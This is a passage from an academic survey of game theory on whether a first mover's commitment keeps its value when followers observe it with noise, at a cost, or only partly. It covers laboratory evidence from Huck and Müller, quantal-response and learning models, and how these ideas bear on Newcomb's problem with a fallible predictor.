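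If the fee is below 0.0625, the follower always looks, and a leader with average cost gets the full advantage of 200. If the fee is above 0.25, the follower never looks and the advantage disappears. Between these two fees, either can happen. A fee of 0.25 is tiny compared with the roughly 900 that the follower earns when it faces a Stackelberg leader. A fee of 1 would be worth paying only if the standard deviation of the leader's cost were at least 2, a fifth of the average cost. Even a small fee for looking can therefore threaten commitment in markets where firms know each other's business well.

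### Buying a more precise signal

Pelosse reaches the opposite conclusion about contests in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*. In Morgan and Várdy's model, the follower either pays for a perfect view or sees nothing, whereas Pelosse's follower chooses how precise a signal to buy. A defendant might make such a choice when deciding how thoroughly to investigate the plaintiff's case before a trial. At a precision of 0.8, the signal shows the leader's true effort 80% of the time and a random one otherwise, and the follower can't tell which. Greater precision costs more, and perfect precision is unaffordable.

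Pelosse agrees that commitment has no value if the leader picks a single effort for certain. But he finds another equilibrium when the leader is the favourite, the party more likely to win if both moved at once. In this equilibrium the leader randomises and earns more than it would if the follower saw its effort perfectly and for free. Pelosse attributes the loss of value in Morgan and Várdy's model to the follower having to observe the leader's effort either fully or not at all.

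His model also assumes, unusually, that the pattern of false signals can depend on how the leader made its choice, which the follower doesn't observe. If the leader randomises, it leaves the choice to a trusted third party with a randomising device, and any false signal is a fresh draw from the same distribution. If the leader picks a single effort itself, false signals can come from any distribution. A spy's or a journalist's mistakes would not normally depend on the leader's private randomising device, so the result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary noisy reports. It is still a reason not to extend Morgan and Várdy's theorem to every kind of costly observation.

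### Inferring a commitment from a sample

So far the leader has committed to a single action, even if it chose that action at random. A leader may instead commit to the probabilities with which it will choose each action. This is the usual assumption in security games, where a defender allocates limited guards and an attacker decides where to strike. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, mentions applications to airports, air marshals, ports and patrols against poachers. The defender has to act every day, while the attacker can watch for weeks before acting once, so the defender can build a reputation for following particular probabilities.

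In Bagwell's game, a reputation for playing S slightly more than half the time earns the leader nearly 5.5, compared with 5 for always playing S. But an observer who sees only a limited number of the leader's moves can't know the mixture exactly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a follower who sees a given number of independent moves, takes their frequencies as its estimate of the mixture, and plays the best reply to that estimate.

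They show that when the ideal commitment is a mixture, it is not robust to even a tiny amount of such uncertainty, except in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The ideal mixture lies exactly on the boundary between two of the follower's replies, so a small misjudgement can change which one it chooses. They propose moving the mixture slightly away from that boundary. The leader gives up some payoff in each round, but the follower's reply becomes more reliable, and the leader's payoff approaches the ideal one as the number of observed moves grows.

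Applying their follower to Bagwell's payoffs gives the figures below. The follower plays S if most of the moves it has seen were S.

| Moves the follower sees | Leader's payoff if it plays S half the time | A safer share of S | Leader's payoff with the safer share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 | 100% | 5 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 75% | 5.18 |
| 101 | 4.5 | 60% | 5.36 |
| 1,001 | 4.5 | 55% | 5.45 |

A leader who plays S exactly half the time gets 4.5 however long the follower watches, because half of all samples contain more C than S. A leader who plays S more often than that, to allow for sampling error, loses little, and this margin can shrink as the sample grows.

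In a zero-sum game, the follower's best reply is the worst one for the leader, so if the follower misestimates the leader's mixture, the error can only help a leader who keeps to the ideal mixture. In one of Muthukumar and Sahai's examples, the leader is guaranteed a payoff of 0.5 if the follower knows the mixture, but averages 0.75 if the follower has seen only one move. For other games, they prove a limit on how much a leader can gain by making its mixture hard to estimate.

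These results are much more favorable to commitment than Bagwell's, but they assume a different follower. Muthukumar and Sahai's follower does not know the leader's payoffs and starts with no firm expectation, so it learns from what it sees. Suppose instead that the follower was certain from the start that the leader had committed to playing S 60% of the time. Any sample is possible under that mixture, so no sample would change the follower's mind, and it would always play S. The leader would then do better to commit to C, as in Bagwell's proof.

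The effect of an error also depends on whether the follower is mistaken about the commitment or only about a single action drawn from it. An attacker may misjudge a guard's schedule after watching for a week. Or it may know the schedule, because the defender has published it and can't depart from it, but have a poor view of where the guard is tonight. In Bagwell's game, the second kind of error doesn't harm the leader and even helps a little.

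Suppose the leader is bound to play S with a probability just above 99%, everyone knows this, and the follower receives a report of the action drawn that is wrong 1% of the time. After a report of C, the follower still thinks S slightly more likely, so it plays S whatever the report. The leader gets 5.01. In the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays S almost equally often but gets 4.99, because the follower has to punish reports of C to keep the leader from switching. No such punishment is needed when the leader's mixture is known and binding. With a 10% error rate the leader could get 5.1, and if the follower could not observe the action at all, nearly 5.5. Bagwell's result concerns errors in observing the commitment itself, rather than the action drawn from a known mixture.

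### Commitments that are only partly visible

A defender may have some guards in uniform and others in plain clothes. An attacker who watches for long enough learns how the defender uses the uniformed guards but nothing about the others. Conitzer models this by sorting the leader's actions into groups. The follower sees which group the leader's action belongs to, but not the action itself. The leader can therefore build a reputation for how often it uses each group, but within a group it will always take whichever action suits it best, and the follower knows that.

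In his example, the leader chooses among four actions and the follower between A and B. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader plays a | 7, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Leader plays b | 6, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Leader plays c | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Leader plays d | 4, 1 | 1, 0 |

If the follower sees nothing, the leader plays a, which is best for it whichever column the follower chooses. The follower responds with B, and the leader gets 2. If the follower can observe the whole mixture, the leader commits to playing a and b each half the time. The follower is then willing to play A, and the leader averages 6.5.

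Now suppose the follower can't tell a from b, or c from d. A promise to play b is worthless, because the leader would always play a instead. But the leader can still commit to playing c or d half the time. In its best solution, it plays a and d half the time each, and the follower plays A and B equally often. The leader then averages 4.5 from a and 2.5 from d, or 3.5 overall. It would like to play a every time, but the follower would notice. It has no reason to switch from d to c, because c also gives it 2.5.

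Partial visibility is worth 1.5 to this leader, compared with 4.5 for full visibility. The leader gains that 1.5 by using actions that are visibly bad for it. Action b would serve its purpose with a smaller sacrifice, so the leader has to sacrifice more in the visible part of its conduct because the rest is hidden. The solution also depends on the follower mixing in exactly the right proportion, since otherwise the leader would prefer one of c and d to the other.

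Partial visibility can leave the leader worse off than if the follower saw nothing. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2022) studies leaders who can commit to a set of actions but remain free to choose within it. It shows that the same analysis applies if the leader chooses a single action and the follower learns only which set it belongs to. If the sets are intervals that don't overlap, such as "output below 1.5" and "output of 1.5 or more", the leader gets at least its lowest simultaneous-move payoff and at most its Stackelberg payoff.

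In their duopoly example, a leader whose output is fully observed would produce 1 unit, drive the follower out and earn 0.40. If both firms moved at once, it would earn about 0.12. With the two intervals just mentioned, the leader produces 1.5 units and earns 0.15. A leader in the upper interval would always like to produce less, so the follower expects the lowest output the interval allows and stays out of the market. The leader has to produce more than 1 unit to make its commitment visible, which removes most of the gain.

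The lower limit no longer holds with other sets. Suppose the follower can tell only whether the leader's output is inside or outside the band from 1/8 to 1/3. There is an equilibrium in which a follower who learns that the output is outside the band expects it to be 1/8 and produces a great deal. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, but that is inside the band. The best output outside it is 1/8, so the follower's expectation is correct. The leader does better to produce 1/3, inside the band, which earns it about 0.08. A leader who could choose not to commit would be sure of at least 0.12.

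## Do observers ignore the signal? Experiments and learning

In Bagwell's argument, a follower who expects S and receives a report of C concludes that the report is wrong and plays S anyway. The leader then has no reason to keep to S. Economists have tested this in the laboratory, and most subjects believed the surprising report.

### Reports on envelopes

Huck and Müller ran their experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin in early 1998. Their payoffs kept the incentives of Bagwell's example, with one unit worth 1.60 Deutschmarks (DM). The leader got DM 4.80 at SS and DM 3.20 at CC. To keep concerns about fairness from dominating the results, they made the two players' payoffs unequal in every outcome, with about the same inequality at SS and CC.

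The experimenters assigned 40 economics undergraduates to each of three treatments, with error rates of 0, 1% and 10%. Half the subjects in each treatment were leaders throughout and half were followers. Subjects played five rounds, each time with a new anonymous partner. In the treatments with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered chips then determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the wrong one on the outside. The follower read the outside, wrote down a reply and only then opened the envelope, and so learned after each round whether the report had been correct.

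Play at the 10% error rate was still changing after five rounds, so Huck and Müller added a ten-round session with 22 new subjects.

| Error rate | Plays | SS | CC | Leaders playing S in the first round | Leaders playing S in the last round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 69% | 22% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 74% | 13% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 100 | 47% | 40% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
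| 10%, ten rounds | 110 | 61% | 24% | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When reports could be wrong, play moved toward SS, whereas Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts CC. Only the first rounds at the 10% error rate looked anything like his prediction. In the ten-round session, eight of the eleven leaders began with C, and all eight switched to S in the second round, although four of them had just earned DM 6.40, the highest payoff in the game.

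The treatment without errors is a weaker benchmark than it seems. Leaders in that treatment played C 23 times, but only three of those choices followed a bad experience with S. Huck and Müller suspect that these subjects understood the game after two rounds and got bored, while the envelopes kept subjects in the other treatments attentive. The rise from 69% to 74% is therefore poor evidence that a little noise helps leaders.

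Huck and Müller also had no treatment in which followers learned nothing. This matters because the value of commitment is a comparison with that case, and, as they mention, people may behave differently merely because one of them has already moved. But the order of moves alone can't explain the results, because followers replied very differently to the two reports.

### What followers did with each report

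In the three sessions with errors, followers who received the signal s replied with C in 16 of 208 cases, or 7.7%. Huck and Müller give the total as 212, but that is the number of times leaders played S; their round-by-round figures show 208 signals of s. In the treatment without errors, followers who saw S itself replied with C in 8 of 77 cases, or 10.4%. Followers were thus no more likely to reply with C when the signal could be wrong.

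Bagwell's argument against the Stackelberg outcome depends on how followers respond to the other signal, c. Followers received c 102 times and replied with C 88 times. Ten of the 102 signals were false, because the leader had played S. The published counts imply that followers believed at least nine of these ten and replied with C.

Bagwell's follower might have done the same in these sessions, so this may not be the direct refutation it appears to be. By Bayes' rule, answering c with C is the better reply whenever leaders play C more often than signals err. In the last round at the 1% error rate, one leader in 20 played C, five times the error rate. At 10%, C was more common than errors in every round except the second round of the ten-round session, when one leader in 11 played it. S was always more common than errors too, so matching the signal was the best reply to leaders' actual play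 in every round except that one.

So the experiment is evidence against Bagwell's premise that the follower is certain of the leader's action, but it provides little evidence about how people reason when they are nearly certain. With 20 leaders and an error rate of 1%, a report of C is credible even if only one leader plays C. To test the reasoning, an experimenter could replace the leaders with a computer that plays C one time in a thousand, tell the followers so, and see whether they dismiss a report of C that is wrong ten times out of eleven.

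Huck and Müller concluded that experienced subjects might have been playing the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. For the last round of the 1% treatment and the last round of the ten-round session, they could not reject the equilibrium's predictions about how often leaders chose S or how followers replied to c. But followers received c only once in the first of these rounds and four times in the second, so almost any prediction about their replies would have passed the test.

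The remaining rounds fit the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium less well. In that equilibrium, with a 10% error rate, followers answer c with S 37.5% of the time. In the second half of the ten-round session, the actual followers did so in one of 15 cases. If each reply had a 37.5% chance of being S, a count this low would occur less than 1% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because the same followers made several of these replies.

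Leaders in that equilibrium should also earn the same from S and C, but the leaders in the experiment earned more from S. At the 1% error rate, they earned an average of DM 4.45 from S and DM 3.95 from C. At 10%, the averages over both sessions were DM 4.43 and DM 3.75. Most leaders therefore had a clear reason to prefer S.

The abstract of the paper published in 2000 mentions four versions of the game instead of three. It again reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players, but omits the working paper's claim of some support for the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. The narrower claim is easier to defend, because the evidence is weaker than 410 plays would suggest. Each treatment was a single session (two at the 10% error rate) in which subjects kept meeting new partners and influencing one another.

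Müller studied the game again in a 2001 note on signal quality and the timing of moves. According to Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, both experiments found that followers tend to ignore low levels of noise and play the best reply to the signal, and that leaders exploit this by playing S.

### Fees, missing reports and resentment

When followers must pay to see the leader's action, they can ignore it by not looking. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that Morgan and Várdy studied such games in the laboratory in 2004 and found that commitment kept its value when the fee was low but lost it when the fee was high.

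The low-fee result contradicts the pure equilibrium, in which no follower ever looks, but agrees with the mixed one. The high-fee result is less useful for telling the equilibria apart, since they all give CC if the fee is high enough. Comparing several low fees would be a sharper test, because with Bagwell's payoffs, followers in the mixed equilibrium look equally often at every low fee. If people looked less as the fee rose, their behavior would not fit that equilibrium, even if leaders still gained from committing.

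In the duopoly experiments of *Noisy leadership*, chance determined whether followers saw the leader's output. Gueth and colleagues found that followers who didn't see it tried to predict it and replied optimally to their prediction. People can therefore act on an expectation about a move they haven't seen, which is part of what Bagwell requires. They seem less willing to keep to that expectation when a report contradicts it.

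Followers who saw a large output tended to produce slightly more than their best reply, which helps explain why leaders gained less than theory predicts. Gueth and colleagues suggest that followers saw the equal division at the Cournot outcome as fair and punished leaders who tried to get more, and that this made leaders more cautious.

Even slight punishment of this kind can greatly reduce the value of commitment. In the earlier duopoly, the Cournot output is 40 and the Stackelberg output is 60. Suppose a follower who sees the leader's output adds one unit to its best reply for every ten units the leader produces above 40. The leader then does best to produce about 53, and the value of commitment falls from 200 to 107. The follower produces only 1.3 units more than its best reply, which costs it less than 2 out of a profit of about 1,111. So even when the follower observes the leader's output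 perfectly, the leader may not get the full value of commitment, because the follower may resent it.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer mention one more experiment in which chance determined what the second party saw, a 2006 bargaining study by Fischer, Güth, Müller and Stiehler. As in the duopoly experiments, first movers gained at least as much when their moves were more likely to be seen.

Moving first can also be a disadvantage. Hörtnagl, Kerschbamer and Stracke (2019), in *Competing for market shares*, compared simultaneous and sequential contests between identical players who shared a prize. Neither player had a material reason to commit early, so the order of moves should not have mattered, but the second mover did better. Hörtnagl and colleagues attribute this to the first mover's uncertainty about how the other would respond and the second mover's ability to settle the outcome.

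Some of Huck and Müller's leaders felt the same uncertainty. In the last three of the ten rounds, the same two leaders made every choice of C. They explained afterwards that C seemed less risky, because S could leave them with DM 1.60, the worst payoff in the game.

### Taking the signal at face value

Huck and Müller explain their results by saying that followers tend to treat the signal as if it were the action and play the best reply to it, and that leaders anticipate or learn this and therefore play S.

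Under this explanation, a follower takes signals at face value and always answers c with C, whereas a follower in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium often answers c with S. The subjects answered c with S in 4 of 18 cases at a 1% error rate and in 10 of 84 cases at 10%. The result at 10% is much closer to the face-value prediction, while the 18 cases at 1% are too few to conclude much from.

Followers who take the signal at face value are hard to distinguish from those who use Bayes' rule sensibly, because both reply the same way whenever each of the leader's actions is more common than errors. Their replies would differ if leaders almost never played C. A Bayesian follower would then ignore a report of C, but a face-value follower would still act on it, and the leader could rely on that even if followers had no doubt about its type.

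The explanation also does not account for the followers who answered s with C, or for the leaders who kept playing C although S paid more. The two cautious leaders suggest that some people play C by disposition. They made up 18% of the leaders in their session, more than the 10% error rate, so their presence alone justified followers in believing c. That is the equilibrium with fixed types, in which all other leaders strictly prefer S and followers match the signal. In the last three rounds, the other nine leaders always played S, and followers matched 32 of 33 signals.

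### Mistakes that depend on their cost

Quantal response offers another answer. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced this solution concept, in which better actions are likelier but not certain, in the 1990s. In its usual form, a player who expects to gain d by choosing one of two actions over the other chooses the better one with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λd)).

The number λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. At λ = 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player's choices approach those of someone who never makes a mistake. In a quantal-response equilibrium, each player correctly anticipates the other's behavior, including how often the other will err.

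This differs from adding a fixed rate of trembles, because players make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. At λ = 2.5, a player takes the better action 92% of the time if it is worth one unit more, but only about 62% of the time if it is worth 0.2 more. Leaders play C now and then, which makes the signal c believable, and they play S often enough to make s believable too.

The table compares Huck and Müller's results with three explanations. The quantal-response figures come from solving the model for Bagwell's payoffs, not from a published paper, and use λ = 2.5, which was chosen to fit these data. The 10% results combine both sessions.

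| | Leaders playing S | Followers playing S after s | Followers playing S after c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **1% error rate** | | | |
| Experiment | 83% | 90% | 22% |
| Noisy Stackelberg equilibrium | 99% | 100% | 49% |
| Signal taken at face value | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Quantal response | 83% | 92% | 9% |
| **10% error rate** | | | |
| Experiment | 61% | 94% | 12% |
| Noisy Stackelberg equilibrium | 90% | 100% | 37.5% |
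| Signal taken at face value | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Quantal response | 62% | 90% | 15% |

With a single value of λ, the model comes close to nearly all the figures. It also explains why more leaders played C when reports were less reliable. In the model, S is worth about 0.63 units more than C to a leader when the error rate is 1%, but only about 0.20 more when it is 10%. Leaders therefore lose less by mistakenly playing C at the higher error rate, so more of them do it.

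At this value of λ, the game has only one quantal-response equilibrium, and it is not near CC. This is because leaders who mostly played C would still play S by mistake often enough for followers to believe a report of S. With a 1% error rate, a second equilibrium, near CC, appears only when λ is somewhere between 6 and 7, when leaders who favour C almost never play S, so only very precise players can get stuck there.

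Subjects seem to have become more precise with experience. In the second half of the ten-round session, leaders played S in 43 of 55 cases (78%). Followers played S in 39 of 40 cases (98%) after seeing s and in 1 of 15 (7%) after seeing c. A λ of 4 gives 78%, 98% and 15%, which is again closer to the data than the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

A model with an adjustable parameter has an advantage in such comparisons, and averages don't show who made the choices. This version of quantal response gives every leader the same chance of playing C in each round, which doesn't fit a session in which the same two people made all the late choices of C. In the treatment without errors, one follower punished every leader who played S from the second round on. Lasting differences between people explain such cases better than independent mistakes do. The data are stronger evidence against exact equilibrium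 play than for one of these two sources of doubt over the other, and either source makes the signal worth heeding.

### Giving up an expectation after an unlikely report

Kim keeps the assumption that players never make mistakes but lets the follower drop its equilibrium belief after a signal whose likelihood is below some threshold. Kim also defines a stricter concept, the limit perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which requires a pair of strategies to be an equilibrium under this rule for every sufficiently small threshold. The follower's beliefs may change with the threshold.

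In Bagwell's example, CC passes this stricter test but the Stackelberg outcome does not, because when the threshold is small enough, the follower again treats a report of C as an error.

The leader can do better in games with a continuous range of actions. Kim proves that the Stackelberg action passes even the stricter test if there is no limit to how severely the follower can punish the leader. As the threshold shrinks, the follower abandons its belief only after rarer signals, but it can then adopt a more extreme belief. Its best reply to that belief hurts the leader more, so even a small chance of this punishment deters the leader from deviating. Kim compares this to "boiling-in-oil" strategies in the economics of employment contracts.

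The condition is hard to meet in practice. In Kim's example of two firms that compete on price, the second firm punishes the first by cutting its own price. With the earlier numbers (α = 12 and β = γ = 1), the second firm's best reply to a price of zero is to charge 6. If prices can't be negative, no belief about the first firm's price justifies charging less than that, and the theorem no longer applies.

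In the two-action game, Kim's rule allows the leader to always play S and the follower to always answer c with C. The noisy Stackelberg equilibrium allows neither behaviour. Followers' replies to c fit Kim's rule better, but face-value replies and fixed types imply the same behaviour. Kim's rule also allows CC, so it can't explain why play moved away from CC in every session with errors.

Kim's distinctive claim is that rare signals should unsettle an expectation more easily than common ones. Kim cites experiments by Grether (1992) and Holt and Smith (2009) in which people departed further from Bayes' rule after unlikely events. Huck and Müller's data show no such pattern. Followers answered c with C in 14 of 18 cases when errors were rare and in 74 of 84 cases when they were common. With only 18 cases in the first group, the difference is too small to count against Kim. But a signal that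 errs one time in ten is hardly rare in the sense Kim's rule requires, and ordinary doubt about the leader is enough to explain why followers still believed it.

### What longer learning might do

Oechssler and Schlag studied players who adjust their behaviour through learning or imitation instead of working out an equilibrium in advance. They found that such play mostly ends at CC, which appears to contradict Huck and Müller's results.

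Time may explain the difference. If all leaders play S, a follower who ignores the signal does slightly better than one who matches it, because the signal is sometimes wrong. With Huck and Müller's payoffs and a 1% error rate, the gain is less than two pfennigs a round, while their subjects earned an average of about DM 25 for the whole session. Subjects would not notice so small a gain within five rounds.

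A simple model of imitation, not taken from Oechssler and Schlag, gives an idea of how fast followers might learn to ignore the signal. Suppose nine followers in ten match the signal and the rest always play S, and let the ratio between the two groups change at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs, measured in Bagwell's units. Enough followers ignore the signal for leaders to do better with C after about 215 rounds with a 1% error rate, and after about 17 rounds with a 10% error rate. Huck and Müller's longest session had 10 rounds.

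Leaders then turn to C, which makes the signal informative again. Depending on the learning process, followers may respond by matching the signal again, and leaders may return to S, or some followers may settle on playing C whatever they see. If enough of them do, no leader gains by returning to S, and play remains at CC.

This drift requires leaders to play C less often than signals err. Huck and Müller's leaders almost never met that condition, so their followers had little to gain from ignoring the signal, and more rounds of the same play would not have changed that. The slow drift to CC threatens commitment only once nearly all leaders in a population make the same choice. If some leaders remain cautious, careless or new to the game, followers who believe the signal will keep doing better than those who ignore it.

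## Does commitment explain one-boxing when the predictor can err?

In the commitment explanation of one-boxing, the predictor plays the role of Bagwell's follower, who acts second and has only fallible evidence of what the first mover did. No published work seems to apply Bagwell's theorem to Newcomb's problem, so the equilibrium calculations below do not come from the literature.

The agent either binds itself to one-boxing before the forecast (S) or arrives unbound and takes both boxes (C). The predictor receives a signal of this choice, s or c, which is wrong with probability ε, and then decides whether to fill the opaque box. Whether the agent gains by binding itself depends on how the predictor uses the signal.

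### A predictor that acts on its signal

A mechanical predictor fills the box after s and leaves it empty after c, whatever it believed beforehand. The agent then expects

from S: (1 − ε) × $1,000,000

from C: ε × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The agent does better by binding itself to one-box whenever the predictor's error rate, ε, is below 0.4995. With a 1% error rate, the agent expects $990,000 if it binds itself and $11,000 if it does not.

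This is the same 50.05% accuracy above which one-boxers do better on average. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 60%, but Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one.

Most writers on the problem have something like a mechanical predictor in mind. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) notes that the predictor in this literature "is generally not strategic". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a computer experiment in which the predictor follows an explicit rule. The predictor reads the probability that a learning program will one-box, and its chance of forecasting one-boxing rises linearly with that probability. With $10 in the opaque box, one-boxing is best when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%, which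 is what the formula gives if the other box holds $1.

Bagwell's argument does not apply to such a predictor, because it forecasts without a prior and so never dismisses a signal as an error.

### A predictor that weighs its signal

A strategic predictor gets a reward for being right, so it combines the signal with what it already believed. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reports that Bar-Hillel and Margalit gave the predictor this motive in 1972. But they took the predictor's accuracy as given, although it should follow from how both sides behave.

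Weber also describes an example from monetary policy in which the public is the predictor. The government does best if it expands the money supply when the public doesn't expect it to, because employment rises. The second-best outcome is no expansion when the public expects none. The third is an expansion that the public expects, which produces only inflation. The worst is a recession, which follows if the public expects an expansion and the government doesn't carry it out. The leader's payoffs in Bagwell's game have the same order. A public that understands the government's incentives won't simply believe a report that the government has committed to not expanding the money supply.

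If the predictor gets the same reward for every correct forecast, it fills the opaque box when it thinks one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing. By Bagwell's argument, in the only pure equilibrium every agent two-boxes, every opaque box is empty, and each agent leaves with $1,000. An agent that bound itself to one-boxing anyway would leave with nothing.

There are also two mixed equilibria. In both, the agent must be indifferent between binding and not binding. Binding always costs the agent $1,000, so it must raise the chance of a full box by 0.001, the ratio of the two prizes. With a 1% error rate, binding raises the probability of the signal s from 0.01 to 0.99. The probability that the predictor fills the box must therefore be 0.001/0.98, or about 0.00102, higher after s than after c.

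In the equilibrium that favours the agent, 99% of agents bind themselves. The predictor always fills the box after signal s and fills it with probability 0.99898 after signal c. In the other equilibrium, 1% of agents bind themselves, and the predictor fills the box with probability 0.00102 after s and never after c.

| Predictor with a 1% error rate | Agents who bind themselves | Chance of a full box if the agent binds itself | Chance of a full box if it does not | Agent's average payoff | Correct forecasts |
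| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanical | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | 99% |
| Strategic, favourable mixed equilibrium | 99% | 0.99999 | 0.99899 | $999,990 | 99% |
| Strategic, unfavourable mixed equilibrium | 1% | 0.00101 | 0.00001 | $1,010 | 99% |
| Strategic, pure equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1,000 | 100% |

Among 100,000 agents in the favourable mixed equilibrium, 99,000 bind themselves and 1,000 do not and take both boxes. The predictor leaves about one box empty in each group. Two-boxers therefore find the million 99.9% of the time, so the objection that two-boxers end up poor fails here.

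By the measure used for Bagwell's game, commitment is worth $998,990 here, because agents would get only $1,000 from a predictor that saw nothing. But a single agent facing the strategic predictor gains nothing by binding itself to one-box. Binding raises its chance of a full box by 0.001, which is worth $1,000, the same amount it gives up by one-boxing. With the mechanical predictor, the increase is 0.98, which is an excellent reason to bind. In the favourable equilibrium, then, nearly everyone still gets the million, but no individual agent has a reason to one-box.

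It also requires two-boxers to be exactly as common as errors, and real people are less uniform than that. Of Gardner's readers who favoured one box or two, 71% chose one. When both choices are more common than errors, as in the earlier case with fixed types, a strategic predictor will act on a signal of the coming choice just as a mechanical one would. The pure equilibrium is a danger mainly for agents the predictor believes are all alike, such as a group it knows contains only causal decision theorists.

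### Agents who toss a coin

Nozick's rule that the box stays empty if the agent randomises is another problem for the mixed equilibria. If each agent decided at random whether to bind itself, a predictor that followed the rule might leave every box empty. The equilibria make more sense if each agent has a definite plan and the predictor is unsure which agents have which plan.

Without Nozick's rule, an agent could exploit a predictor that sees its plan but cannot foresee the result of a coin toss. If the agent were bound to one-box with a probability of 51%, a predictor rewarded for being right would fill the box, and the agent would average $1,000,490. A commenter on *How to formalize predictors*, an online discussion, distinguishes such a mind reader from a Laplace demon, which can also predict the toss and so cannot be exploited this way.

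If agents randomise, a predictor can also be accurate even when an agent's choice gives the agent no further evidence about what is in the box. In an example of Neal's, half the participants plan to one-box with 80% probability and the other half with 20% probability. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has settled on the 80% plan already knows that the box is full, whichever way the random choice turns out, so taking one box is no further evidence of the million.

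### Accuracy and base rates

The predictor is right 99% of the time in three of the four cases in the table, yet the value of binding ranges from enormous to zero. In the favourable mixed equilibrium, 99% of agents one-box, so a strategic predictor could be right just as often by filling every box without observing any of them.

Isaac Levi raised this issue in 1975. According to Neal, Levi took "highly accurate" to mean that most forecasts are right overall, and concluded that Newcomb's problem has no determinate solution, because forecasts can be accurate overall but poor for either one-boxers or two-boxers. Neal replies that the natural requirement is equal accuracy for both groups. The favourable mixed equilibrium fails this test because its predictor correctly forecasts about 99.999% of one-boxers but only about 0.1% of two-boxers.

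If the two accuracies differ, an evidential decision theorist should take one box when they add up to more than 1.001. In both mixed equilibria the accuracies add up to exactly 1.001, so an evidential decision theorist is indifferent as well.

A predictor may have to make more mistakes to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal imagines a population in which 80% of people belong to a category where 5% one-box, and the other 20% to a category where 55% do. A predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would be right 85% of the time. If it forecast the majority choice in each category, it would be right 87% of the time overall, but only 73% of the time for one-boxers. To be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, it would have to randomise some of its forecasts, and it could then be right at most 77% of the time. A predictor paid for each correct forecast would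 have no reason to do this.

A 1992 experiment by Shafir and Tversky, which Neal examines, shows the same gap between overall accuracy and information. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choices from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, but 65% of the participants took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Overall, that is only about five percentage points better than predicting one-boxing for everyone, which cannot distinguish the two groups at all. Neal notes that this comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

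Even equal accuracy does not ensure that a binding promise to one-box will be profitable. Suppose Neal's predictor sorts people by birthplace, height, brain volume and whether they have studied philosophy. With enough such facts, its accuracy could well exceed 50.05%, and a participant who knows little about the categories could reasonably take one-boxing as evidence that the box is full. But a binding promise to one-box would change none of these facts, so it would leave the prediction unchanged and lose the person $1,000. An evidential decision theorist might still one-box, but the value of commitment could not explain that choice.

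In Neal's "impersonal" version, the predictor makes one forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population would do. Participants know how large the majority is but not which choice it favours. A participant who regards herself as typical can treat her own choice as evidence of what the majority does, so one-boxing still looks like good news. But everyone finds the same thing in the box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers. Neal uses this case to argue that taking both boxes is the rational choice when a forecast rests on statistics about categories.

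Neal also criticises a published story in which the predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Nearly all such students take both boxes, so the contestant can infer before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Neal concludes that she does not face a Newcomb problem. Her situation resembles Bagwell's pure equilibrium, in which the predictor is always right and does not need evidence about the individual.

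### Weber and the chance of a late look

Now suppose that the predictor sees the agent's choice with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. Missing evidence does even less harm here than in Bagwell's game, where the leader kept the whole value of commitment if p was above one half. Binding itself adds p × $1,000,000 to the agent's expected payoff and costs $1,000, so if p is above 0.001, every agent binds itself and gets the full $1,000,000. This holds even when the evidence is missing 99.8% of the time, whereas a report that always arrives and is right 99% of the time still allows an equilibrium in which everyone gets $1,000.

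Weber's resolution of Newcomb's problem uses the same algebra, but not to model early commitment. In his model, the predictor sets the contents of the box, and the agent chooses without seeing them. The agent believes that with probability p the predictor will then observe the choice and revise the contents. The predictor loses if the contents don't match the choice. A risk-neutral agent takes one box if p is at least 0.001, and otherwise takes both.

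The predictor knows p and can work out what the agent will do, so in equilibrium it is always right. If p is one half, it fills the box and the agent takes only that box. If p is 0.0005, it leaves the box empty and the agent takes both. The predictor is right in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from its record which choice earns more. Weber adds that if agents' beliefs about p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a predictor that knew nothing about the individual would still be right 99.9% of the time. This accuracy again reflects only the base rate, since 99.9% of these agents would one-box.

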